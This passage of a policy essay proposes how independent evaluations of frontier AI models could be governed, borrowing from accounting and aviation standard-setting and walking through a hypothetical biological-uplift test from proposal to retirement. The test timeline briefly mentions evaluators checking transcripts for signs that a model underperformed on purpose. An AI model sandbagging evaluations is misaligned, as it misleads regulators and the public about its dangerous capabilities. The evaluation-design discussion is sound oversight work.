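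5. If the Commission wants to, it sends a draft regulation to a committee of member states.
6. If the committee approves, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object. If neither does, the Commission writes the standard into EU law.

Companies and accountants help draft the accounting standards, and elected governments make the final decision. The standards have spread to more than 140 countries and territories, although the United States has never required them for its own companies. An evaluation standard might also last without US participation, at least for reporting.

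Governments don't entirely trust the private advisers. Accountancy Age's *EU watchdog to oversee EFRAG advice on IFRS* (2006) reported that the Commission had set up a panel to check whether EFRAG's advice was balanced, because EFRAG represented accountants, auditors and their clients. The extra steps also take time. According to the accounting site Ciferi, EU companies lost a whole reporting cycle in which they could have adopted a recent standard, IFRS 18, early, because they had to wait for its approval.

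The worst failure came in October 2008, when banks were losing billions on assets they had to value at falling market prices and European governments threatened to change the rule themselves. The IASB's trustees let the board skip public consultation. On 13 October it allowed banks to move some assets into categories that didn't use market prices, backdated to 1 July, and the Commission wrote the change into EU law two days later. Deutsche Bank alone avoided more than €800 million of write-downs that quarter. Governments could put similar pressure on an evaluation body, for instance by threatening to drop its standard unless it rewrote a test their leading lab had just failed.

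Industry money was also a problem. In 2001 the foundation behind the IASB asked Enron, the energy company, for $500,000 over five years. According to an email that a US senator later made public, an Enron executive wanted to know whether the donation would bring access to the rule-making. A ban on industry money for specifications would have prevented the request.

### Aviation and its two organisations

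In aviation, governments and companies have separate organisations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets safety standards. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) represents the airlines, agrees on things like airport and baggage codes, and requires its members to pass a safety audit. A new ICAO standard goes through these steps:

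1. A government, an ICAO body or an organisation such as IATA proposes it.
2. A commission of technical experts, whom governments nominate, sends it to a specialist panel. IATA can take part in the panel's work.
3. Governments and industry organisations comment on the draft, usually for about three months.
4. ICAO's Council adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote of its member states.
5. The standard takes effect after at least three months, unless a majority of all member states disapprove.
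6. Each government writes it into national law, or notifies ICAO of how its own rules differ.

The last two steps would suit a threshold for AI models. Most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, but under ICAO's rules a country accepts a standard by default and has to say so if it departs from it. Airlines supply expertise but have no vote.

The aviation system's weakness is that countries rely on each other's regulators. ICAO audits governments and doesn't inspect aircraft designs, so other countries largely accepted the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. China's regulator grounded it the day after the second crash, and Europe's followed before the FAA did so on the third day. If countries come to accept each other's AI evaluations, each will need the right to withdraw that acceptance at once.

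The countries in that case at least knew what the FAA had approved, whereas the details of some AI tests will have to stay secret.

### Handling dangerous findings

A full report on how a model helps with a biological weapon would help someone to build one. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, confidential findings for the lab, and classified details of what the model can do. They warn that officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits in advance on what can be classified. A small group with security clearances would pass on what intelligence agencies know about real threats, so testers could improve their tests without the government writing them.

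Applied to a failed biology test, the levels might look like this:

| Reader | What they see |
|---|---|
| The public | The model's version, who tested it and for how long, whether it passed, and what the evaluator couldn't check |
| The lab | Also the topics where the model gave too much help, without the secret questions |
| The regulator and the body that oversees evaluators | The full report, under strict security |
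| Officials with clearances | The full report, with intelligence on who might use such help |

Rosenbacke and colleagues add a rule that a record's content can be secret but its existence can't, and that whoever withholds something has to give a reason and an end date. The end date matters when a model fails a test. If the model is unreleased, announcing the failure at once does the public little harm. If people are already using the model, criminals learn from the announcement which one to try, so the lab should get a short, fixed period to repair it first.

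The American government has gone much further towards secrecy. In May 2026 its testing centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified settings, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). White House officials then had the announcement taken down and told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The voluntary testing framework that followed does not require the government or the companies to publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported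 that the government also refused to give key documents to a nonprofit, Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that settled a lawsuit.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends some of this, arguing that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which any government would keep private. That is a fair argument for an intelligence programme, but it doesn't help the public know whether a model is safe. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some details of the tests should be classified, but points out that the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging it are fairly harmless to publish. Unless these are public, outsiders can't tell whether a lab passed on merit or because it had friends in the administration.

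Security clearances are awkward for an international body. Governments normally clear their own citizens and share secrets with close allies, so most countries on the body would have to trust findings their delegates had not seen. A government could also keep a critic off the most important committees by refusing a clearance without explanation. The body could reduce this risk by letting several governments clear people and publishing the number of refusals.

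### One test, from proposal to retirement

One hypothetical example is a test of how much a model helps an untrained person with the work behind a biological weapon. Such a test is needed. CBS News reported that in September Anthropic said it had shut down several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to such weapons.

A nonprofit such as SecureBio proposes the test to a specification body that takes no industry money and has members from governments and civil society. The proposal describes the harm, the kind of person the model might help to cause it, and the decision the result will inform. Officials with clearances advise on whether the threat is realistic. Labs comment in writing, and the body votes on whether to go ahead.

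A public laboratory then checks that the test is valid, meaning that models with higher scores give people more help. It recruits 80 people without laboratory training, gives half of them a model, and sets them all harmless tasks that need similar skills. Suppose 10 of the 40 without the model succeed (25%) and 22 of the 40 with it (55%). The difference is 30 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 50. The laboratory repeats the study with weaker and stronger models and compares the results with each model's score on a set of 100 automated questions. This takes months, so it has to be finished before any lab submits a new model. During the 30-day window, evaluators rely on the automated questions.

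The specification body recommends a threshold, and each government adopts it or declares a different one, as in aviation. Suppose it chooses 50%, the score at which novices' chances of success had doubled in the laboratory's studies. A new model then answers 45 of the 100 questions correctly. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10

so the model's true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 55%. If a model fails only when it is clearly above the threshold, it needs a score of 60 or more to fail, and this one passes. If a model passes only when it is clearly below, it needs 40 or less, and this one fails. The gap between the two rules is 20 points. Whoever sets the threshold should choose the rule as well, before any results come in.

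The fund administrator assigns an evaluator before the lab hands over the model. The 30 days might go like this:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | The lab provides the model with and without safeguards. The evaluator checks that it is the version the lab plans to release. |
| 5–14 | The evaluator runs the questions, and biologists probe the model by hand. |
| 15–19 | The evaluator reads transcripts for errors and for signs that the model did badly on purpose. |
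| 20–26 | The lab replies and repairs its safeguards, and the evaluator tests the repairs. |
| 27–30 | A second evaluator reruns a sample, and the report goes to the regulator. |

The testing period should start only when the lab has provided everything the testers need, or a lab could use up the time by being slow. Each leading lab releases a model about every two months, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Five labs would therefore need 30 tests a year. If each test took 30 days and they were evenly spread, two or three would be running at any time. Labs tend to release models at the same time as their rivals, so the fund would need at least four or five qualified teams, each with government-cleared biologists.

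If the model fails, a regulator decides what to do. It might allow a release with stronger safeguards if they pass a further test, but that wouldn't work for an open-weight model. Regulators in many countries couldn't act at all. Britain has one of the best test institutes, but *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists legal powers to get access to models and a "power to stop" among the gaps that need filling.

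An appeal on technical grounds goes to evaluators who had no part in the first test, and the fund pays them from a reserve. They have ten days to decide, and the lab does not release the model in the meantime. Questions of law go to a court. Civil society groups should also be able to appeal when a model passes. If only labs could appeal, the process would never correct a mistake that had let a dangerous model through.

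The specification body retires the test when its questions leak, or when new research shows that the score no longer tracks real help. Rising scores alone aren't enough reason to retire it. Once every new model exceeds 50%, the test no longer distinguishes between frontier models, but it still shows that all of them need safeguards. The body should then make those safeguards compulsory by default and have testers spend their time trying to break them. Before replacing a test, it should also run the old and new versions side by side on a few models.

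| Stage | Labs | States | Civil society | Where capture is easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Advise | Decide | Decide | Donors pay only for tests of the dangers they worry about |
| Validity check | Stay out, except to supply older models | Decide, through a public laboratory | Advise | The few scientists with the skills hope to work for a lab |
| Threshold | Advise | Decide | Decide on the recommendation only | A government protects its own lab |
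| Test | Provide access | Advise on threats | Carry it out, if the evaluator is a nonprofit | Software defaults, or a lab that delays access |
| Action on a failure | Reply | Decide | Stay out | A regulator fears the cost to a national champion |
| Appeal | May appeal | Decide, if it reaches a court | May appeal | Panel members need the next contract |
| Retirement | Advise | Decide | Decide | Labs call an inconvenient test outdated |

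Civil society decides fewer matters than it would with a third of the votes in a single multistakeholder body. In return, labs decide only whether to appeal, and they lose the veto they would have under group voting. Labs would be reluctant to accept this without a law, and a government might grant them more influence in exchange for their cooperation.

Dividing the work also makes it easier to shift blame, and the problem grows with the number of organisations. If a dangerous model got through, the evaluator could blame the questions, the public laboratory could blame the threshold, and the regulator could point out that the model had passed. It would be worth borrowing from Rosenbacke and colleagues and having a named person sign every handover, so that an inquiry would know whom to ask.
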